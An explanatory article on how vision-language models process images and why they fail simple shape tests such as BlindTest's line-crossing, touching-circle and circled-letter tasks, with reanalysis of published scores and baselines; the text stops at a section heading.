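# Simple shape tests and the perception failures of vision-language models

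## How a vision-language model takes in an image, and how simple shape tests work

A vision-language model (VLM) is a model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. It can add up the items on a photographed restaurant bill, or find the year in which sales peaked on a chart. OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude all accept images, and their developers usually compare them on large collections of exam questions, charts and scanned documents.

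In a simple shape test, a researcher draws a few lines, circles or squares on a blank canvas and asks the model a question that a young child could answer by looking, such as whether two circles touch or how many squares there are. These tests attract attention because models that score well on exams and chart questions have failed them. *Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) introduced one such set, BlindTest, on which four leading commercial models averaged 58%. Such errors can arise at several stages as a model turns pixels into a written answer.

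### From pixels to an answer

One of BlindTest's drawings shows two filled circles side by side on a white canvas 384 pixels wide and high. Each circle is 96 pixels across, and the gap between them is about 5 pixels. A user sends the drawing to a model and asks whether the circles are touching.

Software first brings the picture to a size the model can handle. Many vision encoders (the networks that turn an image into numbers) accept only one fixed size, commonly 384 by 384 pixels, so this drawing can go in unchanged. BlindTest also contains the same arrangement on a canvas of 1,155 pixels, where the gap is about 14 pixels wide. Shrinking that canvas to 384 pixels brings the gap back to 5, so the extra detail is lost before encoding begins. Some systems limit that loss by tiling, which means cutting a large image into squares and encoding each one separately, usually along with a reduced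 copy of the whole. According to the settings that Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues list for GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model in mid-2024, a low-resolution mode represented an image by 85 tokens, the units that a language model processes. A high-resolution mode used those 85 plus 170 for every tile of 512 by 512 pixels, so an image filling four tiles used 765 tokens.

The encoder then divides the image into patches, small squares that often measure 14 by 14 pixels. A 384-pixel canvas holds 27 whole patches in each direction, or 729 in total. Each patch starts out as 588 numbers (14 × 14 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value), and a first layer converts them into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The encoder also adds a signal for the patch's position. In the example, the gap runs from about pixel 190 to pixel 194, counted from the left edge, and the column of patches that contains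 it runs from 182 to 196. At its narrowest, the gap lies inside a single patch, with a sliver of circle on either side. The patch's 588 numbers still include the values of the white pixels, so lying inside one patch does not by itself hide the gap.

Over a stack of further layers, each patch's vector takes up information from the others until it describes the patch in its surroundings, for instance as the right-hand edge of a disc with another disc close by. Training determines which details remain in the vectors. CLIP and SigLIP, which Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues describe as the two most common encoders, learned from pairs of images and captions. Training pushed the vectors of an image and its own caption together and those of mismatched pairs apart. Few captions mention how much white space separates two discs, so this training may not preserve that detail.

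The encoder's output goes to a projector, a single layer or small network that converts it into vectors of the length the language model expects. These vectors are the visual tokens. Some designs also shorten the sequence around this point by token merging, which combines neighbouring visual tokens. The crudest method is average pooling, which replaces a group of vectors with their mean. Merging every four tokens into one would reduce the drawing of the two circles from 729 tokens to roughly 180.

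Finally, the language model takes in the visual tokens and the words of the question as one sequence, and writes its answer one token at a time. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of models from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives a limit of 256,000 tokens for a sequence, which can interleave text, images and video. In the design described here, the language model has no access to the pixels, so whatever it writes about the gap must come from the visual tokens or from a guess based on the usual answers to such questions.

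### Late fusion

The encoder in this design finishes processing the image without using the question, an arrangement known as late fusion. The visual tokens for the two circles are therefore the same whether the user asks if the circles touch or what colour they are. A person asked about the gap between the circles would look there. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that late fusion may explain the errors on circles, because a model that had the question first might extract more accurate information from the gap.

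This is a conjecture, and one of the paper's own results counts against its simplest form. In two small open models, a linear classifier could recover from the encoder's output whether the circles overlapped, so encoding the image without the question had not destroyed that information. Late fusion could still do harm by leaving the information in a form that the language model has trouble using.

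An earlier version of the same paper described VLMs as relying on "early fusion", while the latest version uses "late fusion". Both labels are defensible. The visual tokens enter at the very start of the language model, so fusion is early relative to that model, but the image is combined with the question only after the encoder has finished. "Late fusion" fits the argument about the question.

Some commercial models may not have this design. Anyone can inspect LLaVA-OneVision, an open model in which a SigLIP encoder feeds a Qwen2 language model, or Phi-3.5-vision, which uses CLIP, but outside researchers cannot inspect GPT-4o in the same way. *VLM Reality Check* (2026), a workshop paper that evaluates both kinds of model, places GPT-4o, GPT-5.x and Gemini 3.x in a family of "unified multimodal transformers". An explanation based on late fusion is therefore better supported for the open models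 than for the commercial ones whose scores made BlindTest known.

### BlindTest as an eye test

Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi, Logan Bolton and Anh Totti Nguyen of Auburn University made BlindTest with Mohammad Reza Taesiri of the University of Alberta. They posted the first version of their paper on 9 July 2024. They started from the optometrist's visual acuity test, which uses familiar symbols that patients can name without special knowledge.

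The researchers chose not to test the models on standard optometry charts, such as the Snellen chart with its shrinking rows of letters, the "tumbling E" that points in different directions, and charts that measure sensitivity to contrast. Those charts are all over the internet, so models may have seen them in training, and scores on them might overstate how well the models see. VLMs also did very well on them in preliminary trials. A standard eye chart typically presents single symbols with space between them, which turned out to be easy for the models.

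For BlindTest, the team drew new images in which familiar shapes sit close together, overlap or lie inside one another. They reasoned that the exact position and size of a circle on a white canvas are hard to put into words, so what a vision-language model had learned from text would be little help. BlindTest's questions are only about the shapes, whereas ARC, a well-known set of abstract puzzles also made of simple coloured shapes, tests whether a solver that can already make out the shapes can find the rule behind a pattern.

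The suite has seven tasks:

| Task | What the model has to answer | Drawings | Canvas width in pixels | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line intersections | How often a red and a blue line cross (0 to 2) | 1,800 | 384, 768, 1,152 | 33.3% |
| Two circles | Whether two filled circles touch, or overlap | 768 | 384, 769, 1,155 | 50% |
| Circled letter | Which letter of a 15- to 20-letter string has a red oval around it | 312 | 1,250 | 5.8% |
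| Overlapping shapes | How many circles or pentagons interlock as in the Olympic logo (5 to 9) | 480 | 384, 769, 1,155 | 20% |
| Nested squares | How many squares lie one inside another (2 to 5) | 120 | 1,000 | 25% |
| Grid | How many rows and columns a table has, empty or with a word in each cell | 264 | 500, 1,250, 2,000 | 4.5% |
| Subway map | How many single-coloured paths join two stations (1 to 3) | 180 | 512, 1,024 | 33.3% |

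That makes 3,924 drawings. A program generates each one from a set of coordinates and counts, so the right answer is known exactly without hand labeling.

The variations in the drawings serve as controls. If a model failed because a line was too thin or a canvas too small, it should score higher on versions with thicker lines or more pixels. Four of the tasks come in three canvas sizes and the subway maps in two, while the letters and the nested squares have only one. Lines and outlines come in two or three widths. The circles are filled and have no outline, so the researchers varied their diameter, the distance between them and the direction in which they line up.

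The model also gets each drawing with two wordings of the question, so that the result depends less on any one phrasing. For the lines, it has to say how many times they touch in one version and count the points where they meet in the other. The two wordings for the circles are not equivalent, although the paper describes them that way. If the circles just touch, the correct answer is "yes" to whether they touch but "no" to whether they overlap.

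Most prompts specify a fixed answer format, often a number or letter in curly brackets, and a script extracts the answer and compares it with the correct one. The questions are not multiple choice and give no partial credit, so a model that reports four rows and four columns for a four-by-five grid scores zero.

The team used the commercial models through their APIs, after finding that some of the public chat services did worse on the same material, and kept the default settings. GPT-4o's default temperature was 1.0, so it chose each word at random from the likely candidates, and a repeat run could give somewhat different answers.

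### What the 2024 models scored

In the latest version of the paper, the four commercial models average 58.07%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 77.84%, followed by Gemini 1.5 Pro at 58.48%, GPT-4o at 50.23% and Claude 3 Sonnet at 45.73%. Random guessing would give 24%. The paper assumes, without testing, that people would score 100%.

These averages depend slightly on how the tasks are counted. Each covers eight scores, because circles and pentagons are scored separately although they form one task. That task is among the hardest, so counting it twice lowers the averages. If all seven tasks counted equally, the published scores would give a mean of about 61.3%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 78.7%, and the ranking would stay the same.

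The 24% is only a rough baseline because it assumes random guessing by someone who knows the possible answers. The prompts do not give the model this information, such as the fact that the number of circles lies between five and nine. A model can therefore score below chance, and the weakest of the eight open models in the paper's appendix did, at 18.82%. The strongest, a 72-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision, reached 45.92%, level with Claude 3 Sonnet. When one answer is correct more often than the others, as in the circle task, a model can also beat chance without using the image by always giving that answer.

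Individual scores for the four commercial models varied widely around the average, from under 2% on one task to almost 94% on another. When the researchers spread the letters and shapes further apart, some models scored close to 100% on questions they had been getting wrong, so they probably hadn't misunderstood the questions.

Other figures have been published for the same experiment. TechTalks' *Why vision-language models fail on simple visual tests* (2024) quotes Nguyen giving the mean as 58.57%, and the project page of *Vision language models are blind* (2024) has the same number. The team revised the paper five times up to March 2025 and changed several sets of images. The circled letters, for example, went from 1,248 drawings to 312 on a larger canvas, and the overlapping shapes from 120 to 480. The December 2024 version, in the proceedings of the Asian Conference on Computer Vision,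 already has 58.07% and 77.84%. The project page is also inconsistent. It gives the best model 74.01% in the text and 74.94% in the table, and its summary table appears to list 87.08% for Gemini 1.5 Pro on counting circles, while the table for that task has 20.83%.

The paper's explanation for the failures changed along with its numbers. The abstract on the conference's website attributes them to the conversion of images into tokens. The latest abstract says that the encoders retain enough information but the language models fail to turn it into correct answers. The paper also gained a subtitle that reflects this explanation, "Failing to translate detailed visual features into words".

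Newer models have replaced all four commercial systems, so their scores show how models performed in 2024. Qwen's model card for Qwen3.5-27B lists results on a test it calls "VlmsAreBlind": 75.8% for GPT-5-mini (a smaller OpenAI model from August 2025), 85.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 96.9% for Qwen3.5-27B itself. Qwen reported these figures for its own model and its competitors' models, and they are comparable with the 2024 scores only if the images, prompts and scoring were the same. The highest score may also reflect training on similar images, because the Auburn and Alberta team published the code that draws the test images, and a developer could use it to make any number of training examples. A model trained that way might do well on BlindTest and still fail on shapes that the code does not draw.

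## Counting where two lines cross

The first task in BlindTest is to count how many times a blue line and a red line cross on a white canvas. People do much the same with a line chart when they look for the point where one company's sales overtook another's. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues chose line plots because the models they tested already did well on chart questions and could reasonably be expected to see whether two lines meet.

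### Three heights for each line

Each line consists of two straight segments defined by three points, at the left edge, middle and right edge of the canvas. Only the heights of the points vary. For each point, the program randomly picks one of the 12 rows of an invisible 12 by 12 grid, but it never gives both lines the same height at the same horizontal position. It keeps drawing until it has 100 images for every combination of three canvas sizes, two line widths and three crossing counts (0, 1 or 2), for a total of 1,800 images.

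Suppose that at the left edge, middle and right edge of the canvas, the blue line is at rows 8, 4 and 7, counted from the bottom, and the red line is at rows 5, 6 and 6. Subtracting red from blue gives +3, -2 and +1, so blue starts above red, is below it in the middle and ends above it. Both lines are straight between the left edge and the middle, so the difference falls steadily from +3 to -2 and reaches zero exactly once, three-fifths of the way along. On a 384-pixel canvas, that crossing is at about pixel 115. In the right half, the difference rises from -2 to +1 and reaches zero at about pixel 320.

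Each change of sign is therefore one crossing, so (+3, -2, +1) gives two, (+3, +2, -1) gives one, and (+3, +2, +1) gives none. The program rules out a difference of zero at the three positions, so the count is never ambiguous and the lines cannot touch without crossing. The two wordings of the question therefore have the same correct answer, unlike those for the circles.

The sign rule shows that a model doing this task needs to know only which colour is on top at the left edge, in the middle and at the right edge. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026), which still uses the task, describes it as a test of "precision in pixel-level coordinate alignment", which is much more than the task demands.

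The test also has an equal number of images for each answer, so a model that always gives the same answer scores 33.33%, the same as random guessing. Of the eight possible patterns of plus and minus signs, four give one crossing, two give none and two give two. If the researchers had kept every random drawing, about half would have had one crossing, and a model could have scored around 50% by always answering "1".

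### Accuracy on the line drawings

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues published these scores for the four commercial models, each averaged over the two wordings:

| Model | Thinner lines (0.5% of canvas width) | Thicker lines (1%) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45.00% | 38.22% | 41.61% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 45.22% | 41.61% | 43.41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67.55% | 66.33% | 66.94% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.83% | 74.88% | 75.36% |

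GPT-4o scored 41.61%, only 8 points above chance. If it counted the crossings correctly in some images and picked 0, 1 or 2 at random for the rest, that score would mean it counted correctly in about 12% of images. The same calculation gives 63% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These estimates are rough because the models also gave impossible answers, including 3 and 4 in the published examples.

Five of the eight open models scored slightly higher than GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, but all eight were far below Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The highest-scoring open model, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision, got 48.17%, while its 72-billion-parameter version got 45.83%. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a later commercial model, had the best result in the paper at 85.44%, and its reasoning variant scored 77.50%.

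All four commercial models did slightly worse with thicker lines. The drops of about one point for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are small enough to be noise, but GPT-4o's drop of almost 7 points is not. Larger canvases made little difference. Together, these results make it hard to blame the errors on lines too faint or images too small to make out.

The distance between the lines mattered more. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues measured it as the average gap, in grid rows, at the three fixed positions, which is (3 + 2 + 1) / 3 = 2 for the example above. Accuracy tended to fall as this distance shrank, possibly because closer lines cross at a shallower angle and overlap for longer, which makes it harder to tell which line comes out on top. With the thicker stroke on a 384-pixel canvas, two nearly flat lines that start one row apart, cross, and end one row apart overlap for about 23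 pixels. Lines that start and end six rows apart overlap for only about 4 pixels. Thicker strokes also lengthen the overlap, which would fit the small loss in accuracy with line width.

Closeness cannot explain all the errors, though. The models did worst on images where the lines never cross, and Claude 3 Sonnet had the most trouble with them. In these images, one line stays above the other across the full width, and the vertical gap is always at least one row, or about 32 pixels on the smallest canvas. The shortest distance between two steep lines can be roughly half that, which is still far more than the 5-pixel gap between the circles described earlier. In one published example, the lines are far apart, yet every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet answers incorrectly.

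The prompts may have contributed to these errors. Asking how many times two lines touch implies that they do, and the sample answers showing the format are 5 and 2, not 0. The researchers did not test a neutral question, such as whether the lines cross at all, so the effect of the wording is unknown. They concluded that models can recognise the overall trend of a plot but cannot "zoom in" on details. This explanation fits the errors on close lines better than the errors on lines that are plainly separate.

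### Crossings in knot diagrams

KnotBench, a newer test introduced in *The Gordian Knot for VLMs* (Liu and Liu, 2026), requires much larger counts. It has 14 tasks on drawings of knots. In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop of string, and a knot diagram is a flat drawing of it. Wherever one strand passes over another, the drawing has a crossing, marked by a small break in the lower strand. Most of the tasks require some knot theory, such as deciding whether two different drawings show the same knot, but one is just to count the crossings.

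To make a drawing, a program starts from one of 1,951 known knots and makes 80 to 160 random attempts at small changes, such as adding a loop or sliding one strand across a crossing of two others. These moves change the drawing without changing the knot. The program keeps a list of the crossings throughout, so the correct count is certain. It draws the result with straight segments on an 800-by-800-pixel canvas. Liu and Liu discarded drawings in which strands merged into a blob or ran within five pixels of each other over more than 5% of their length. This removed about 0.5% of the drawings and left 858,318 images.

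The counting task uses 100 images, each with 8 to 20 crossings. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5 were each tested with and without extended reasoning, and an answer counted as correct only if the number was exact. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 9% without reasoning and 14% with it, while GPT-5 scored 8% and 11%. These differences mean little with so few images, since a score of 8 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate of about 4% to 15%.

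Liu and Liu put chance at 0%, because the model could answer with any whole number. Always giving the same number is a tougher baseline. If the images are spread evenly over the range, answering "9" every time would be right about 8% of the time, which is GPT-5's score without reasoning. The models were not told the range, so they could not have chosen this strategy, but the comparison shows that their overall scores are weak evidence that they can count crossings.

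Most wrong answers were off by one to three crossings. Accepting answers within one of the correct number would roughly double the scores, but at least two-thirds of the answers would still be wrong.

Accuracy fell steeply as the diagrams became more complex, but the paper's main text and appendix describe the fall differently. The main text says all four configurations were near-perfect at 8 crossings and at chance by 20, while the appendix says they were above 50% at 8 crossings and close to chance by 17. The totals fit the appendix better. If the images were spread evenly, about eight would have exactly 8 crossings, and a near-perfect score on those would account for all the correct answers GPT-5 gave without reasoning, leaving none for diagrams with 9 or 10. One answer would also shift the accuracy at each count by about 12 points, so neither description is precise.

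### Closeness and number

BlindTest's line task and Liu and Liu's knot-diagram task differ more than Liu and Liu suggest. They present their result as a repeat of the counting failures that BlindTest found, in a setting where there is no doubt about what to count. But the answer in the line task is never higher than two, so keeping count should be easy, and the model has to work out how the lines lie relative to each other. In the knot diagrams, every crossing has its own visible mark and the most crowded drawings are excluded, but the model has to count up to 20 marks.

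In the line task, the distance between the lines is also fairly independent of how many times they cross. If the program swaps the colours at one of the three positions, the distance there stays the same but the other line is now higher. Close pairs of lines should therefore cross no more often than distant pairs, so the number of crossings probably does not explain the lower accuracy on close lines.

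In the knot diagrams, the crossings get closer together as their number grows, because the canvas stays the same size. A diagram with 20 crossings has only 40% as much space for each as a diagram with 8, so falling accuracy could come from the larger number, the tighter spacing or both.

Exact scoring would cause some decline in accuracy as the number of crossings grows, even if each crossing stayed just as easy to see. Suppose a model handles each crossing correctly with the same probability p, independently of the others, and its errors never cancel out. Its chance of getting the whole count right is then p raised to the number of crossings. A 50% success rate at 8 crossings requires a p of about 0.917, which gives 23% at 17 crossings and 18% at 20. Averaged evenly over the test's four ranges (8–10, 11–13, 14–16 and 17–20), the model's accuracy would be about 32%.

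The actual scores were 8 to 14%. Accuracy fell faster than a constant error rate would predict, so each crossing must have become harder to handle as the diagrams grew. Crowding may be the cause, which would make the knot task more like the line task. The models may also have lost track of which crossings they had already counted, which can hardly happen with two lines.

In another KnotBench task, models judge whether two diagrams of the same knot have the same number of crossings. They were right 96 to 100% of the time when they received the diagrams as text, in lists with one entry per crossing. From images, Claude Opus 4.7 was right 67% of the time without reasoning and 65% with it, and GPT-5 45% and 50%, where guessing would give 50%. The models could compare lists of this length, so they struggled to identify the crossings in the images. In a different task, GPT-5 miscounted even a small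 diagram, reporting five crossings where there were four.

Vision-language models also struggle to count in images without crossings. In *Your Vision-Language Model Can't Even Count to 20* (2025), even the best model reached only modest accuracy, and models had particular trouble with pictures containing several types of object. Counting is therefore plausibly a separate difficulty in the knot diagrams, but these results do not show how much of the decline it accounts for.

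*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) separates errors of seeing from errors of counting. Its images show stones on a 19 by 19 board, with one visual token per position. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal vectors, predicts for every token whether it contains a black stone. The sum of these predictions is the "hidden number", the count that the visual tokens support. Comparing it with the true count measures the error from the vision side, and comparing it with the model's answer measures the error that arises afterwards. If a board has 30 black stones and the model answers 27, a hidden number of 30 means the error arose after encoding, while a hidden number of 27 means it arose on the vision side. Because a missed stone and a false detection cancel out in the total, it would be safer to check the individual positions as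 well.

A similar probe for crossings could show whether crowded knot diagrams lose information in the encoder or later. It would have to run on open models rather than on Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5. A simpler experiment, which would work on any model, is to enlarge the canvas along with the number of crossings, so that the spacing stays the same, and see whether accuracy still collapses. Every image would have to fit within the model's size limit, because the model could otherwise shrink the larger canvases and undo the change.

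## Deciding whether two circles touch or overlap

In BlindTest's second task, the model receives an image of two filled circles of the same size, one magenta and one blue, and answers yes or no to whether they touch or overlap. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues meant it to complement the line task because the objects are large instead of thin and the space between them can be much smaller.

### Sixteen gaps

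The canvas is 384, 769 or 1,155 pixels wide, and the circles' diameter is a quarter, a fifth, a sixth or a seventh of that width. The circles lie side by side, one above the other, or along either diagonal. The gap between their edges is d times the diameter, where d takes 16 values from -0.25 to 0.5 in steps of 0.05. A negative d means the circles overlap by that fraction of the diameter. When the circles are apart, the gap ranges from 2.7 to 144 pixels.

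Each combination appears once, which gives 4 × 4 × 16 = 256 images per canvas size and 768 in all. The paper's main text has 224 per canvas size, a figure left over from an earlier version of the task. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues still describe that version on the project page. In it, d started at -0.15, so there were 14 gaps and 672 images.

The appendix also misstates the distance between the two centres as (2 + d) times the diameter, which would keep every pair of circles well apart. The main text's definition requires (1 + d) times the diameter. If "diameter" in the appendix should read "radius", all gaps and overlaps would be half as large as the main text states.

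The correct answers depend only on d:

| Gap | Images | "Are the two circles touching each other?" | "Are the two circles overlapping?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| d below 0 | 240 | Yes | Yes |
| d = 0 | 48 | Yes | No |
| d above 0 | 480 | No | No |

### Accuracy and the constant answer

The four commercial models did far better on this test than on the one with lines. The last two rows of this table are not in the paper, but can be calculated from the number of images with each correct answer.

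| | Overlapping | Touching | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74.74% | 77.08% | 75.91% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 89.58% | 83.33% | 86.46% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.46% | 95.18% | 90.82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.01% | 93.23% | 93.62% |
| Always "No" (calculated) | 68.75% | 62.50% | 65.63% |
| Always "Yes" (calculated) | 31.25% | 37.50% | 34.38% |

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues compare the scores with a chance level of 50%, which is what a coin flip would score whatever the mix of correct answers. But "No" is correct for 11 of the 16 gaps in the overlap question and 10 of the 16 in the touching question, so always answering "No" would score almost 66% across both questions without using the image.

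GPT-4o's result looks much weaker when measured from that baseline. Its 75.91% covers about 52% of the distance from a coin flip to a perfect score, but only 30% of the distance from the constant answer to a perfect score. The corresponding figures for Gemini 1.5 Pro are 87% and 81%, so it clearly used the images. In the earlier version, which had fewer overlapping pairs, always answering "No" to the overlap question would have scored 78.57%, higher than GPT-4o's published score of 71.27%.

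The baseline also helps explain why small open models did well on this task and badly on the others. A LLaVA-OneVision model with half a billion parameters scored 17.28% on the lines, about half the score expected from guessing, but 75.07% on the circles. The circle score accounts for half of the model's 18.82% average across the whole suite. The 8-billion-parameter InternVL-2 scored 91.00% on the circles, slightly above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

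### Errors by gap

The models did worst when the circles just touched or were slightly apart, at d = 0, 0.05 and 0.1. Accuracy rose as the gap widened, but GPT-4o still made mistakes at d = 0.5, where the gap equals a circle's radius. That gap is 27 to 48 pixels wide on the smallest canvas and up to 144 pixels wide on the largest.

In the published examples, GPT-4o correctly said that two circles about 5 pixels apart were not touching, but wrongly said that two others about 29 pixels apart were. Each is a single answer from a model that samples its words at random, so neither proves much alone. Still, if the model's only problem were a fixed limit on how sharply it sees, it would miss the smaller gap first.

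According to Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more inclined to answer "No", while the other models mostly answered "Yes". A bias toward "Yes" can lower accuracy more in this set because it causes errors on the 480 separated pairs, whereas a bias toward "No" causes errors only on the 240 overlapping pairs and, for the touching question, the 48 that just meet.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead of almost 12 points over GPT-4o on the overlap question could come entirely from the mix of images, as two limiting cases show. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 104 of the 768 questions wrong. If all of those errors were "No" answers to circles that did overlap, it recognised 136 of the 240 overlapping pairs, or 57%, and averaging that with a perfect score on the remaining pairs gives 78%. GPT-4o made 194 errors. If they were all "Yes" answers to circles that did not overlap, it was right about 63%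 of those pairs, and the same average is 82%. The mix of images cannot fully explain Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lead on the touching question, because however its 37 errors there were distributed, its average over the two kinds of image would be at least 93%, and GPT-4o's at most 82%.

The newer version of the task added 96 images to the original 672, all with deep overlaps of a fifth or a quarter of the diameter. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's published scores convert to 635 correct answers on the touching question in the original version and 731 in the newer one, a gain of 96. On the overlap question, they convert to 597 and 664, a gain of only 67. If the researchers kept the answers to the original images and added the new ones, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered that the circles touched in all 96 new images but that they did not overlap in 29 of them. The published scores fit that assumption, since no model gains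 more than 96 on either question.

These overlaps are 11 to 72 pixels deep. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had answered that the circles in those 29 images were touching, so it cannot have mistaken them for separate circles. Either it had trouble telling a deep overlap from contact, or it could tell the difference but tended to avoid the answer "overlapping". The same subtraction gives GPT-4o 94 and 95 correct answers out of 96. Almost all of its errors must therefore be on the other images. If nearly all of them were on circles that did not touch, it reported contact for more than a third of those pairs.

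Bunny, an open model with 8 billion parameters, shows the bias toward "Yes" most clearly. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained it on up to 100,000 two-circle images, half with the answer "Yes" and half with "No". After the largest run, it was right about every overlapping pair and wrong about nearly every separated one, as if it had answered "Yes" each time. It scored about 28% on both questions. That overall score alone could suggest general confusion, but the breakdown of accuracy by the gap between the circles shows the bias.

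A fairer summary would give accuracy separately for images where the correct answer is "Yes" and images where it is "No", then average the two. A model that always gave the same answer would score 50%.

### When the circles just touch

In the 48 images with d = 0, the circles share one point and no area, so mathematically they touch without overlapping. But the prompts define neither term, and everyday usage is looser. Someone might say that circles sharing a boundary point overlap a little, or that heavily overlapping circles are not "touching", because that word suggests only contact.

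A drawing made of pixels cannot show two circles meeting at a single point. When two circles 96 pixels across just touch, the space between their edges is less than one pixel wide along a stretch of about 14 pixels, so they appear joined along a seam. At the shallowest overlap, d = -0.05, the seam is about 33 pixels long. The two cases look different, but telling them apart requires judging the seam's length or following the outlines into it. On the largest canvas, the seam between two touching circles is shorter relative to their size, which makes the point of contact easier to recognise.

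The ambiguity matters much more for the top score than for the bottom one, where it hardly matters at all. A model that treated "touching" and "overlapping" as synonyms would get one of the two questions wrong for each of the 48 images in which the circles just touch, and could score at most 96.88% on average. Gemini 1.5 Pro made 46 errors on the overlap question, so the ambiguity could account for many of them. Some were certainly of other kinds, since in one published example it answered that there was no overlap at d = -0.1. GPT-4o made about four times as many errors on that question. The assumption that people would score 100% is also least safe for these 48 images.

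After training on 100,000 images, Bunny's accuracy at d = 0 was 100% on both questions. Since it answered "Yes" to nearly everything else, the most likely explanation is that the scoring for this experiment counted touching circles as overlapping, contrary to the rule for the main test.

*Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* describes a task in which the model decides whether circles overlap, touch or are separated by a subtle gap. BlindTest never offers those three options in one question. Offering them together would remove most of the ambiguity, because a model that chose "touch" would also be ruling out "overlap".

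### Direction, colour and canvas size

Rotating a pair of circles changes neither the gap nor the correct answer, yet it changed the scores considerably. These are averages over the two questions and the three canvas sizes, calculated from the figures in the appendix:

| | One above the other | Side by side | Diagonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 76.0% | 70.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 93.5% | 78.4% | 87.0% |
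| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 94.0% | 91.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 95.1% | 86.2% | 96.6% |

GPT-4o's accuracy varied by 17 points depending on the circles' orientation, more than the 15-point gap between its overall score and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. On diagonal pairs, it scored only 5 points higher than always answering "No" would. The researchers conclude that orientation is not the main source of the errors. That is reasonable, since no single direction is hard for every model, but a model that reliably measured the space between two circles would not depend on direction this much.

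Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with three other pairs of colours, including two shades of grey. Both models scored lowest with the original magenta and blue. With one red and one black circle, GPT-4o rose from 76.10% to 86.91% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 90.93% to 96.72%, cutting their errors by about 45% and 64%. The team concluded that colour made little difference, but the task would have looked considerably easier if they had used red and black from the start.

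Canvas size had less effect. Tripling the canvas width triples the gap in pixels, but GPT-4o gained only about 4 points between the smallest and the largest canvas, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost almost 5. Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed between 93% and 94%. The models may have shrunk the larger canvases before encoding them, and the number of patches a gap spans may matter more than its width in pixels.

### Contact and overlap in newer tests

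*CueClash* (Dan, 2026) tested newer models on contact in three-dimensional scenes. Each image shows four to eight cubes, spheres, cylinders and cones on a grey floor, and the model judges whether a statement about them is true, such as "two of the objects are touching". The tests covered five spatial relations, with 120 statements about each at each difficulty level. The main models were Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, all at low reasoning effort.

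The design avoids the imbalance in BlindTest. Half the statements are true, so always giving the same answer scores 50%. Judging from the flat picture alone also gives the right answer for exactly half of them. For touching, the misleading cue is whether the objects' visible outlines come within 3 pixels of each other. Two objects can look joined because one is in front of the other, or look separate because a third object hides where they meet.

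The three models were 13 to 50 percentage points more accurate on touching when the objects' appearance in the picture matched the correct answer than when it was misleading. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly judged only about 10% of contacts hidden behind other objects. When the models received the objects' coordinates and exact definitions of the relations instead of the image, they judged 99 to 100% of all statements correctly, so they understood what touching meant.

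That result is weak evidence about small gaps because Dan discarded near misses, counting two objects as apart only if the distance between them was more than half the smallest of their widths and heights. All of BlindTest's white gaps, up to and including one radius, would fall in the discarded range. Every misleading statement about touching also involves one object hiding another, so the errors reflect wrong inferences about depth and hidden surfaces. "Not touching" is a reasonable guess about most scenes when no contact is visible.

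*ShapeCodeBench* (2026) uses images closer to the flat circles and has no yes-or-no questions. The model has to write a program that redraws an image of simple shapes, so it must specify a position and size for each one. The best model could do this precisely for two or three shapes that did not overlap. In harder scenes, it missed shapes partly covered by others, or found all the shapes but placed them a few pixels off. An error of 3 pixels would close the narrowest gaps between circles in BlindTest.

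In 2024, Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues ran a similar test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asking it to recreate six images from each BlindTest task in several programming languages. Its copies often differed from the originals in whether the circles touched. The newer result suggests that models have improved on well-separated shapes, but the two experiments used different images, and neither measured the smallest gap a model can detect.

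## Naming the circled letter in a word

The third BlindTest task shows a model a word with a red oval around one letter and asks which letter it is. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues took the idea from earlier work, including a 2023 study of CLIP, in which models recognised whatever was inside a red circle on a photograph. In their version, the circled letter has other letters close beside it.

### A red oval over each letter

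The task uses three strings. "Acknowledgement" has 15 letters and is a common word. "Subdermatoglyphic" has 17 and is the longest English word with no repeated letters. The third, "tHyUiKaRbNqWeOpXcZvM", is a random string of 20 different letters that alternates between lower and upper case. A program draws the oval over each letter in turn, which gives 52 positions.

The main text of the paper describes an earlier version of the task, which had 24 renderings per letter on a 512-pixel canvas (three line widths for the oval, two fonts and four amounts of padding). The current version has six renderings per letter (three line widths and two fonts). Almost all the published scores convert to whole numbers of correct answers only if each letter has six images and two prompts, which shows that the scores come from this smaller set.

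One prompt asks which letter is being circled, and the other asks which character a red oval is highlighting. The script ignores capitalization when it compares answers.

All four commercial models could read the three strings, even with the oval drawn on top, and could recognise a red circle by itself. The task therefore tests whether a model can locate the oval and name the letter there.

### Scores on words and on random letters

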